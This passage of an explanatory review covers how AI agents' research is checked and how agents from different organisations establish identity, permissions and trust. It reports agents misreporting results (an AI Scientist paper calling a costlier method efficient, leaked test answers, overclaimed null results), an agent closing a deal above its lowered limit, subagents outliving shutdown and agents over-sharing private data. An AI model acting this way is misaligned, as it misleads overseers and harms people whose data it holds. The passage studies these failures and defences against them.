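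All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of similar accuracy. The majority vote scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On two other collections, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A laboratory can't always use the best model instead of a vote, because it may not know in advance which model is best.

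Some items are ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall. The models are also older than today's, and reviewing a whole paper is a different task, so the figure of 2.2 shouldn't be applied directly to a panel of reviewers.

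Torres reports that MoltJournal, an experimental server for papers written by agents, draws its reviewers from different model families where possible. This is sensible but may not be enough, since Kohli's panel already came from seven companies. Torres also describes a protein-design team whose separate reviewing agent helped but could not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. Giving reviewers different evidence may do more to keep them from making the same errors. One could read the manuscript, another the cited papers, and a third could run the code.

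### Tracing each claim to its evidence

Rereading a report rarely exposes a wrong fact that fits the rest of the text. At Agents4Science, the economist Min Min Fong presented a study of a San Francisco rule that waives towing fees for low-income people. Science News reports that the AI used in the study kept getting the rule's start date wrong. Fong found the mistake only by checking the original source.

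In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) want deep research systems to make such checks easy for every important claim. They call this property claim-level auditability. An agent is auditable in this sense if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than the research took. The reviewer may use only the report, the cited sources, and a record that connects each claim to the passages and reasoning behind it. An agent is not auditable if the reviewer has to repeat the experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs.

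Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, was given the task of reducing the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method improved accuracy but used 23% more computing operations, and the paper it wrote still described the method as more efficient. A reviewing agent could easily pass this paper, because its methods matched its reported results. Finding the error required comparing the measurements with the original goal. The outside evaluators who did this spent hours going through code and logs, an effort Rasheed and colleagues consider comparable to doing the research by hand.

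A log of the agent's actions would not have been enough, because it records which searches and programs ran but not which result supports which sentence. Rasheed and colleagues propose recording these links while the agent writes and labeling each one with a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", so that conflicts between sources stay visible. They define four measures of how well a system does this. The last column shows the measures applied to an imaginary 40-claim review of a migraine drug.

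| Measure | Definition | Migraine review |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source | 32 of 40, or 0.80 |
| Soundness | Share of citations whose source really supports the claim | 45 of 60, or 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between the sources that the report mentions | 2 of 5, or 0.40 |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 6 minutes |

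Soundness measures citation faithfulness. A review of a drug could score perfectly on soundness and coverage but mention only the trials that favoured the drug. Its contradiction transparency would be low, but that is hard to calculate because somebody first has to find all the conflicts in the evidence.

Auditing mainly takes expert time. At six minutes per claim, checking all 40 claims in the migraine review would take four hours, while a deep research product might write the review in half an hour. By the definition above, the review would be auditable only if "effort" means the time a person would have needed to write it. An expert could instead check ten claims at random in one hour. If four of the 40 claims were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 70% of the time. This check would often show that the review has problems, but it would miss most of the wrong claims.

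Keeping the record also takes work, because the agent has to store passages, classify links and update both when it revises the text. Rasheed and colleagues reply that a record saves money overall, since programs can check each claim in milliseconds and catch errors before they spread. Most of the evidence they cite comes from systems that used similar records to solve tasks more cheaply, so it doesn't establish what auditing a research report would cost. Automatic checks also have to decide whether a source supports a claim, a task similar to the one on which Kohli's nine models made the same mistakes. An expert would still need to review some of the checks' verdicts.

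### Nine hundred agents reviewing one another

The largest test so far of agents checking agents is "A Society of AI Scientists", a study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, released in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks and produced 936 studies with code and data. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or tested small language models, so other agents could check the results by running programs.

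The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. This is a form of claim-level tracing, although it covers the numbers but not the conclusions the agents drew from them. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing a result.

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all submissions had the flaw, an objection at these rates would raise the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 52%.

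The corrected versions described the limitation, and the referees seem to have reacted to that description. According to the agent editor, they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A disclosed weakness can still be a good reason to criticise a paper, but authors have little reason to disclose weaknesses if referees treat both kinds alike. The study also gave 21 text-only judges a simple sanity check using text with its words scrambled, and all 21 failed.

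### Running the code

The journal got much clearer answers by testing the referees' criticisms. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data that authors had deposited.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Criticisms labeled major were about two and a half times as likely to be decisive as those labeled minor. But an editor who relied on the labels would have given too much weight to half of the major criticisms and overlooked 24 minor ones that undid a paper's conclusion. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable at checking numbers against outputs and code against claims.

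Reading code without running it can expose faults that aren't visible in the manuscript. When the journal's referees stopped during a credit outage, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another showed the model which functions it was meant to find, and a third replaced the model's failed attempts with the right answer. Less than two minutes after the editor warned of these problems, an agent checked its own submission, found that test answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

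Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on a larger set of 117 computer science papers written by three coding agents. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone, and then all three coding agents reviewed each paper with access to its code and logs. People separately checked whether the papers matched the files.

| Author | Score from the text, out of 10 | Score with the files | Papers that did not match their files |
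|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

When AI reviewers read only the text, Claude Code's papers scored half a point higher than Codex's, and Claude Code's average matched that of human submissions to ICLR. When reviewers also had the files, Claude Code's lead almost disappeared, although the two reviews used different systems, so the files may not explain all of the drop. Zhang and colleagues found that some papers reported numbers that their own output files contradicted, or comparisons that nobody had run, and reviewers could not detect these problems from the manuscripts alone. Agreement with the files is only a minimum standard, since Codex's papers had few mismatches but 41% of them rested on experiments that were too small. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would be accepted at a leading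 conference, and that both kinds of AI review were too generous.

A more controlled experiment in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* gave the same AI checker different amounts of evidence. The researchers collected 200 cases for each of the four pitfalls they had identified, such as data leakage, and half of the cases contained the flaw. They inserted some flaws by hand because those flaws seldom occurred naturally.

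| Evidence given to the checker | Accuracy | Flaws caught | False alarms on sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

When given only the paper, the checker did no better than guessing. Some papers contained no sign of the problem. For example, one system tested its method on only part of the supplied data and did not mention this in its paper. Access to logs and code improved detection of all four pitfalls, especially data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

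The remaining false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 10 of 100 papers are flawed. At these rates, the checker would flag about 8 of them along with 27 of the 90 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. A journal could use it to select papers for closer examination, but shouldn't reject a paper based on a warning alone. One way to find out whether a warning matters is to turn it into a script, as the guest editor did.

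### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

Rerunning code can't show that a conclusion follows from the results. Agents in the Society study recomputed headline findings from saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. But an experiment with leaked answers would pass this check, because its inflated accuracy would already be in the saved outputs.

Interpretation was the agents' greatest weakness. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so it mattered a great deal how the agents described the rest. In 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a migraine drug helps 16 of 40 patients and a placebo helps 12 of 40. The difference is 10 percentage points, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +31. The result is compatible with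 either a useless drug or a very good one. It would be a mistake for an agent to write "the drug has no effect", and a rerun would not correct it.

Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. When a service limited their requests and returned thousands of errors, they plotted the errors and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Someone who knew where the data came from could have caught this, but another agent with the same files and assumptions might have missed it.

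### How the agents' papers compare with human ones

The Society study also compared 202 of its papers with matched human-written preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | Agents' score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Matching claims to evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
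| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans but introduced far fewer new concepts. The finding about rigour deserves more doubt than the one about novelty. Both judges read only the text, so they could see whether a paper described careful experiments but not whether its code did what the paper said. The study had also found this kind of judge unreliable. The judges' high marks for matching claims to evidence are hard to reconcile with the record of the agents' own journal, which flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Human papers may overclaim as often, but Maier gives no comparable figure.

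The overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, where agents followed a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human-written papers. If the scores are meaningful, a good process may matter more than having agents as authors.

A comparison with human papers adds to the Gemini judges' evidence on novelty. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 conference papers on the subject. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The comparison favours the humans, because conferences select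 papers partly for novelty and the agents' studies weren't selected this way, but the gap is still very large. In separate trials, showing agents one another's scores led them to cluster around an early leader, so reviewing in public may reduce the variety of ideas.

### Repeating the experiment

An independent repetition can catch faults in the original data or apparatus. If test answers have leaked into a program's training data, rerunning the program gives the same high score, but a test it has never seen should give a lower one. The repetition has to change whatever might have caused the error, as the final run in the diamond laboratory did.

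Others often lack what they need to reproduce the original run. Of the 24 systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records of each run. A seed fixes the random choices in a computer experiment, such as the order of the training data. Without it, a different result could come from an error in the first one or just from different random choices. Repeating the experiment several times with new seeds can distinguish these explanations, but it takes more computation.

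The survey found even less checking against the physical world. Nine systems used their results to choose the next step without human involvement. Of these, seven only reran their own procedures, one claimed validation without an outside check, and one used physical measurements but predates language-model agents. This count is weak evidence about laboratory science today, because the survey concentrates on computer science and the diamond laboratory's agents have tested their law on real spins.

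Physical results also need interpretation. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. Repeating the synthesis would not settle such a dispute if the laboratory analysed the product in the same way. The model's own opinion is also a poor check. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

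### Machine-checking a proof

In mathematics, an agent can have its work checked without relying on a model's judgement. People or agents can write proofs in the programming language Lean, whose checking program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A persuasive style therefore doesn't help a proof pass, and a second checker is hardly needed.

Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, used a team of agents to write a Lean proof of a central theorem about matrix-product states. These describe a chain of quantum particles with a small set of matrices. Two sets, $A^i$ and $B^i$, can describe the same chain, and the theorem gives the exact condition. When both are in a standard form, they produce the same states for every length of chain if and only if there is an invertible matrix $X$ with

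$$B^i = X A^i X^{-1}$$

for every $i$.

An orchestrator divided the work among several agents. A scout searched Lean's library for useful existing results and wrote a memo. A proof writer used the memo to write the proof, correcting it whenever Lean reported an error. A simplifier shortened long proofs. Another agent maintained the blueprint, a readable account of every definition and theorem with links to the Lean code, and a reviewer compared the code with the blueprint and the published papers. The cheaper models did most of the searching and auditing, while the strongest ones wrote proofs, because an error in a proof would affect everything built on it.

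The core of the finished proof is about 62,000 lines long and has no unfinished steps. The models cost $20,206 for the whole library, which is more than three times as long as the core. Lu and colleagues estimate from the amount of code that the theorem itself accounts for roughly $5,548 of that. Neither figure includes the human supervisors' time.

That time was necessary because, as Lu and colleagues put it, "Lean checks the proof but not the choice of statement". In the first round, the agents assumed that the matrices met two conditions at once. Mathematicians can usually arrange for either condition to hold, but rarely both. Lean accepted the resulting theorem, which was true but covered only a small part of the cases physicists care about. Many later results relied on the extra assumption, so the agents had to reorganise much of their work to remove it.

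In another case, the agents treated a sum of powers as if it settled down to a single value for long chains. For weights of 1 and −1, the sum is

$$1^N + (-1)^N,$$

which is 2 when the length $N$ is even and 0 when it is odd, and never settles. Again the proof was valid but covered too few cases. The agents found the right approach only after the supervisors told them that the definition was at fault.

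The supervisors reviewed the blueprint six times, with help from reviewing agents, and each round turned up 10 to 30 issues. Most were missing conditions, mismatched definitions or claims that were too general. The supervisors never had to write Lean code or follow individual proofs, so a longer proof did not mean more work for them. An expert who wants to rely on a machine-checked result can likewise concentrate on the definitions and the final statement. Torres notes a gap between the theorem as stated in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication and the version in Lean.

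A checked proof can also fail to help anyone understand why the theorem is true. According to Torres, mathematicians in the GRH Polymath project were organising in November 2026 to extract a readable proof from a formally verified one that nobody yet understood.

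## How an agent shows who it is and what it may do

An agent that checks another's analysis needs the code, data and logs behind it. When the two agents belong to different organisations, each organisation decides what the other can see. Digital credentials help to establish who runs an agent and what it is allowed to do, but they can't replace checking its analysis.

### One exchange between two organisations

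Suppose a university has unpublished data from a migraine trial, and its agent asks an outside laboratory's agent to analyse them. The agents could exchange messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol (a set of shared technical rules) for agents that work together. The laboratory's agent could then read the data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

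Each step of the exchange produces some evidence, and all of it has limits:

| Step | Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent | Agent Card | What the publisher claims the agent can do | Whether the claims are true |
| Checking its identity | Signature on the card | Who signed the card, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the agent's analysis is right and whether it will keep the data private |
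| Showing authority | Access token | That the university's system approved the access | Whether the person who agreed to it had the right to share the data |
| Passing on permissions | Scopes of the access token | Which operations the data server should allow | What the laboratory does with data it has copied |
| Keeping a record | Signed logs | What each organisation has put forward as its account | Whether the account is true and complete |

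An access token is a digital pass, unrelated to the tokens that measure a model's text.

### Finding the laboratory's agent

A2A agents publish an Agent Card, a file that identifies the agent and lists its abilities. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that the card also gives the address for sending requests and the method callers must use to prove their identity. The card sits at a standard address on the provider's website, so the university's agent can find it without a central directory if it already knows the laboratory's site. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must include a name, a description and a list of skills, but the provider, security requirements and signature are optional. A card can therefore list clinical statistics as a skill without identifying the organisation behind the agent.

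The university has to check for itself whether the description is accurate. A2A won't help much, because it lets agents collaborate without sharing their internal reasoning, plans or tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle opaque execution, and it protects the laboratory's methods. If the university wants the analysis code and logs, it should ask for them in its request.

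### Checking its identity

To sign its card, the laboratory first puts the contents into a standard order and layout, so that the same card always produces the same text. It then computes a signature from this text with a private key that only it holds. The university's agent checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the contents since. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists this verification among the additions.

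The public key needs checking too. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the verifying software fetches it from a set of keys that the signature points to. An impostor could sign a fake card and point to their own key, so the university needs a list of keys or issuers that it already trusts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the operator is responsible for maintaining this list, and that a valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is safe or reliable. For example, the laboratory could replace the model behind its agent with a worse one without changing the card.

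A signed identity doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep information private either. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. An honest laboratory could run such an agent without knowing that it leaks.

The laboratory also needs to know who is contacting it. A2A relies on ordinary web security to identify the sender, such as API keys or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, rather than putting the sender's identity in the message. The laboratory's server then applies its own rules about what each caller may do.

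### Showing whose authority it has

The laboratory's agent now needs the trial data, which the university keeps on an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the agent gets access:

1. The agent requests the data without an access token. The server refuses, and its reply indicates which permission the agent needs and where to apply.
2. The agent identifies itself to the university's authorization server, the system that issues access tokens.
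3. A browser window opens, and a person with rights over the data approves the request.
4. The authorization server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The agent must also supply a secret that it created earlier, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The agent sends the access token with every request, and the data server checks it each time.

A valid access token shows that the university's authorization server approved the access, but not that the researcher who clicked "approve" understood the request or that the patients had agreed to let an outside laboratory see their records. Anyone who steals a copy of the token can use it until it expires, because this type of token works for whoever holds it.

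The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it harder for one authorization server to impersonate another. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that agents must now check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it. But MCP only recommends that servers include the name. If a response omits it and the server has not announced that it includes the name, the agent continues without the check. According to Model Context Protocol, a future version is expected to make the name compulsory. Agents also may not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another, according to the MCP list of changes.

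All of this applies only if the university chooses to use it, because authorization is optional in MCP. A data server that "supports MCP" may therefore have no restrictions on access.

### How permissions should narrow

MCP divides permissions into scopes. For example, the scope "files:read" might let an agent read files but not change them. Agents should request only the scopes they need, a rule called least privilege. Each access token also works with only one server, so the laboratory's agent can't use the university's token to open a hospital's database.

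Scopes can still accumulate during a task. If an agent finds midway that it needs another permission, Model Context Protocol has it request a new access token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. This prevents interruptions, but by the end of a long task the agent may hold several permissions it no longer uses.

When agents delegate work, permissions should shrink. If $P_i$ is the set of permissions that one agent holds and $N_{i+1}$ is the set that the next agent's task requires, the next agent should receive

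$$P_{i+1} = P_i \cap N_{i+1},$$

which means only the permissions that appear in both sets. It then gets nothing that the first agent lacks and nothing that its own task doesn't need. In the migraine example, the chain might look like this:

| Holder | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| University researcher | Read, edit and share all the trial's records | At the end of the project |
| University's agent | Read the records and share a version without names | On Friday |
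| Laboratory's agent | Read the version without names and share parts of it with subagents | On Thursday |
| Laboratory's subagent | Read the treatment groups and attack counts | After one hour |

Reid and colleagues recommend this narrowing and also want agents to recheck their authority before every important action. They describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. While it negotiates over several days, its owner notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

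An agent can also get around a narrow permission by asking a more powerful agent for help. The laboratory's subagent can't read patients' names, but the university's agent can. If the subagent requests the names and the university's agent treats the request as legitimate, the names leak without anybody breaking into the database. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. The university's agent should check what the subagent itself may receive, even when a trusted partner passes on the request.

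Delegation also makes work harder to cancel, because subagents may keep running after the laboratory shuts down their lead agent. Reid and colleagues advise having the lead agent pass the shutdown signal to its subagents and giving every subagent a time limit in case the signal fails.

In *OpenKedge*, He and Yu (2026) propose tying permission even more closely to the task. An agent submits a proposal describing the result it wants instead of acting directly. The system checks the proposal against current conditions and fixed policies. If the proposal passes, the system creates a temporary identity that can perform only that action, on that resource, for a limited time. He and Yu propose this because an authorised action can still be harmful. For example, an agent with permission to delete databases might delete one that looks unused but that another program needs. They tested the system on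 business records and simulated cloud computing, where the software can block a harmful change before it happens.

Blocking is much harder once the laboratory has copied the records, because no permission system can take them back. Instead of sharing the records, the university could have the laboratory's agent write an analysis program. The university would then run the program on its own computers and release only the results. Reid and colleagues describe a similar control, in which one agent writes a script and separate software runs it while blocking unauthorised data transfers. The drawback is that the laboratory can't browse the raw records, which is how analysts often notice problems in the data.

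### Why responsibility becomes hard to trace

Suppose the laboratory's subagent hires another company's agent to do the statistics. That agent leaves out patients who quit the trial, so the final report exaggerates the drug's benefit. The university's log contains one request and one report. The laboratory's log contains a second request. The decision to exclude patients appears only in the company's log, which the university has no right to see. If the three organisations use different names for the same agents and tasks, even the three logs together may not show what happened.

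The university needs to know which agent caused the error and who is responsible for that agent. A log can show which agent it was but not always who is responsible for it, for instance when several people's agents share one login. Sometimes no single agent is at fault. The university's agent may have asked for an analysis of "complete cases", meaning patients with no missing measurements. The company's agent may have taken this to mean patients who finished the trial, and the laboratory's subagent may have seen no reason to ask which was meant. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that only the group as a whole can be held responsible.

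Partners can make their agents' actions easier to trace by setting up a common identity system and a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. Each organisation then signs the record of what its own agents did. The signature commits the organisation to that account, so it could not later give a different version without contradicting itself. As Reid and colleagues point out, though, a signature doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

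Partners can also assign responsibility in advance. The university's contract could make the laboratory responsible for every agent it hires, directly or indirectly. The university would then know whom to hold accountable even if nobody could identify the decision that caused the error. The laboratory would also have good reason to be careful about whom its subagents hire.

### Standards in progress

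A2A and MCP specify how agents present credentials, but they leave each organisation to decide which issuers to trust. Common rules on this are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for information on the security of AI agents, but the request does not set a standard.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a reply to NIST, compares 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 threats in nine categories, including identity and provenance. It reports that no framework covers most of the threats in any category, but it also gives the best one, from the security organisation OWASP, 65.3% coverage overall. Both statements can be true only if they measure coverage differently. The higher figure may be a share of the available points, since the scoring gave partial credit. The percentages are also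 rough because a language model drew up the initial list of threats, which an expert then reviewed. They still suggest that an organisation can follow a respected framework and leave many of these threats unaddressed.

Technology companies may also adopt identity systems that don't work together, and Reid and colleagues find that no institution has clearly taken responsibility for connecting them. Payments are further ahead. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. Mastercard already had agreements with the banks, whereas a university and a laboratory that have never worked together may have no intermediary that both trust.

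### Who can apply which controls

An organisation that runs every agent itself can apply all the main controls, but the more its agents deal with outsiders, the more it depends on others. The table lists some of the controls that Reid and colleagues describe.

| Setting | Who can act | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Single-organisation | The organisation | A separate identity for each running agent, a named owner, narrowing permissions, a log of the whole chain, shutdown that reaches subagents |
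| Federated | Each partner, for its own agents | Human approval of major commitments, separate working memory for each partner, filters on outgoing data |
| Federated | The partners jointly, or a platform | Shared identities and logs, agreed definitions, joint testing, a delay before a deal becomes final |
| Open | The organisation, for its own agents | Few tools, limits on spending and on the rate of actions, distrust of all incoming content |
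| Open | Standards bodies, governments and groups of operators | Public identity systems, signatures on shared tools, monitoring across many agents |

The technology for linking each agent to an accountable person already exists, so the main obstacle within one organisation is usually the effort required. In a federated setting, a partner can do its own part well and still be unable to reconstruct an error if the others keep poor records. Some shared controls also work better for purchases than for research. For example, a delay gives a university time to cancel an equipment order, but it doesn't help once unpublished data have reached a competitor.

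The university and the laboratory are in the federated setting only if they have agreed on common rules. If the university's agent simply found the laboratory's card online, the exchange is in the open setting, even if the card has a valid signature. The signature identifies the laboratory but doesn't commit it to confidentiality or to a way of settling disputes.

### Public registries and blockchains

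A public registry could help strangers identify each other's agents, and the technical parts for one exist. Decentralised identifiers are identity records that don't depend on a single company, and verifiable credentials are signed statements that others can check, such as "this agent belongs to the University of Leeds". But Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that no widely trusted organisation issued such credentials to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. No comparable body has the standing or funding to do this for agents.

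Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central authority, because nobody knows everyone who might rely on it. Existing decentralised systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which is inconvenient for an agent that runs for months.

A listing in a public registry shows little about an agent, because agents can add themselves to some registries, as they did in AI Village, a long-running public experiment. Listings in tool directories deserve similar caution. The UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later, so an agent looking for a statistics tool may well find one that another agent wrote and no person reviewed.

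Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that blockchains could supply the missing infrastructure. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold jointly, so no single participant can change it unnoticed. The case for it is strongest in the open setting, where organisations share no identity provider, access policy or audit system and may not agree on who should run one. The university could look up the laboratory's identity on the shared record. Programs stored on the blockchain, known as smart contracts, could enforce limits on delegation and release payment when the work is done. The blockchain would also record every later change of permission, and both sides could check it.

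Zhu and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct, whether the information it found is true or whether a tool is safe to use. It would preserve a fabricated analysis as reliably as a sound one. They therefore recommend using the blockchain only for items such as credentials, permissions and records of who did what, and keeping the agents' reasoning off it.

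Even for those items, a blockchain still needs a trusted issuer to confirm that an agent belongs to the university before others can rely on the record. Reid and colleagues found this confirmation missing. A permanent public record could also reveal who is working with whom on unpublished research. Partners who already have an agreement can get most of the benefit from a shared log with signed entries, without a blockchain.

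### What more trust costs

Narrow permissions and repeated checks slow work down, so an organisation may be tempted to relax them for agents it trusts. Trusting quickly helped in the game from *Trust Between AI Agents*, but trust can also do harm. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured that harm in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, using 1,488 exchanges in which one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needed the team's total pay for a budget. The reply counted as over-exposure if it included more than the task required, such as names and individual salaries.

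The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, default or high. The table shows the share of exchanges with over-exposure when the agents ran on AgentScope, one of three software frameworks in the study.

| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

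Over-exposure rose with trust for every model, partly because the trust setting itself controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. The size of the increase is therefore more informative than its direction. Over-exposure also differed between frameworks. At low trust, DeepSeek's rate was 12% on AgentScope and 38% on AutoGen.

The study is weaker evidence that trust helps. Xu and colleagues report that higher trust made tasks more successful, but the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B match its over-exposure rates, and they cite the same chart for both. They appear to have counted the same outcomes twice, so their figures don't establish how much success or speed an organisation would gain by accepting the extra risk.

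Agents revealed too much in 41% of exchanges that involved urgent or unexpected requests, but in only 20% of those where the other agent impersonated somebody. A university's agent may therefore need its strictest limits when a familiar partner urgently asks for extra data.

Two defences reduced over-exposure at high trust. One split the sensitive information among several agents, so no single agent could reveal all of it. This lowered the rate from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama-3-8B. The other added a guardian agent that checked replies before they were sent, which lowered the rate to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama-3-8B. Splitting the information raised over-exposure at low trust, from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek, because the agents had to exchange more messages and the strict scoring counted some of the extra details. Xu and colleagues recommend using both defences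 together but tested them only separately.

Another approach is to make permissions depend on several kinds of trust, as Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose. An agent can be polite and cooperative while its answers are wrong, so their system scores its accuracy and its conduct separately, along with three other qualities. If an agent passes a share $\rho$ of the checks on one quality, and each failure counts $\omega$ times as much as a success, its score settles at

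$$T = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \omega(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\omega = 3$, an agent that passes 90% of its accuracy checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores about 0.13. A low accuracy score then pulls down the others. If $T_1$ is the accuracy score, $T_2$ the conduct score and $C$ the strength of the link between them, the system uses an adjusted conduct score of

$$\tilde{T}_2 = T_2\,\bigl(1 - C(1 - T_1)\bigr).$$

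Suppose an agent behaves agreeably and has a conduct score of 0.95, but its accuracy score has fallen to 0.13. With $C = 0.8$, its adjusted conduct score is only about 0.29. The system recalculates the scores after every interaction and withdraws any permission whose threshold the agent no longer meets, so an agent can't keep its permissions through agreeable behavior alone.

Nipu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent whose accuracy has collapsed cannot keep high-risk permissions through good conduct. They tested this with numerical simulations, not language models. The proof assumes that the system has an informative check for each quality, but the university has no reliable accuracy check when it sends out data that nobody has analysed before. In the simulations, the system withdrew permissions within a few interactions of an agent turning bad. That might be soon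 enough to stop a series of purchases, but an agent can copy a whole data set in a single request.

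## How track records and shared rules support trust

When two organisations have never worked together, each can ask how well the other's agent has served earlier clients. A reputation is an estimate of how an agent will behave, computed from records of how it has behaved. It could help the university choose a laboratory to analyse its migraine data, if the records are accurate and the laboratory's agent still works as it did then. Some research platforms also use agents' records to decide who may publish or use shared computers.

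### Turning a record into a score

Early work on computational trust came from online markets, where people had to deal with strangers. Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002), in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation*, noted that online businesses lagged behind ordinary shops in relationships based on trust and reputation. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to score a trader:

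$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{good} + 1}{\text{good} + \text{bad} + 2}$$

The score estimates the chance that the next result will be good. "Good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad results so far. The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting everyone with one good and one bad result.

| Agent | Good results | Bad results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 18 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Unreliable | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
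| Unreliable, under a new name | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

An agent with ten good and ten bad results would score 0.50, the same as a newcomer, although its clients know far more about it. Jøsang and Ismail's full method therefore keeps a probability distribution, which is wide for a newcomer and narrows as results come in.

Someone also has to judge which results were good. A buyer soon sees whether a parcel contains the right item, but a university may learn only months later that an analysis left out patients who quit the trial. Until then, it can rate only how convincing the report looks. Even buyers seem to rate strategically. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a study of eBay in which almost all ratings were positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings were also highly correlated, which suggests that people returned praise and retaliated against criticism.

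### How a good score can mislead

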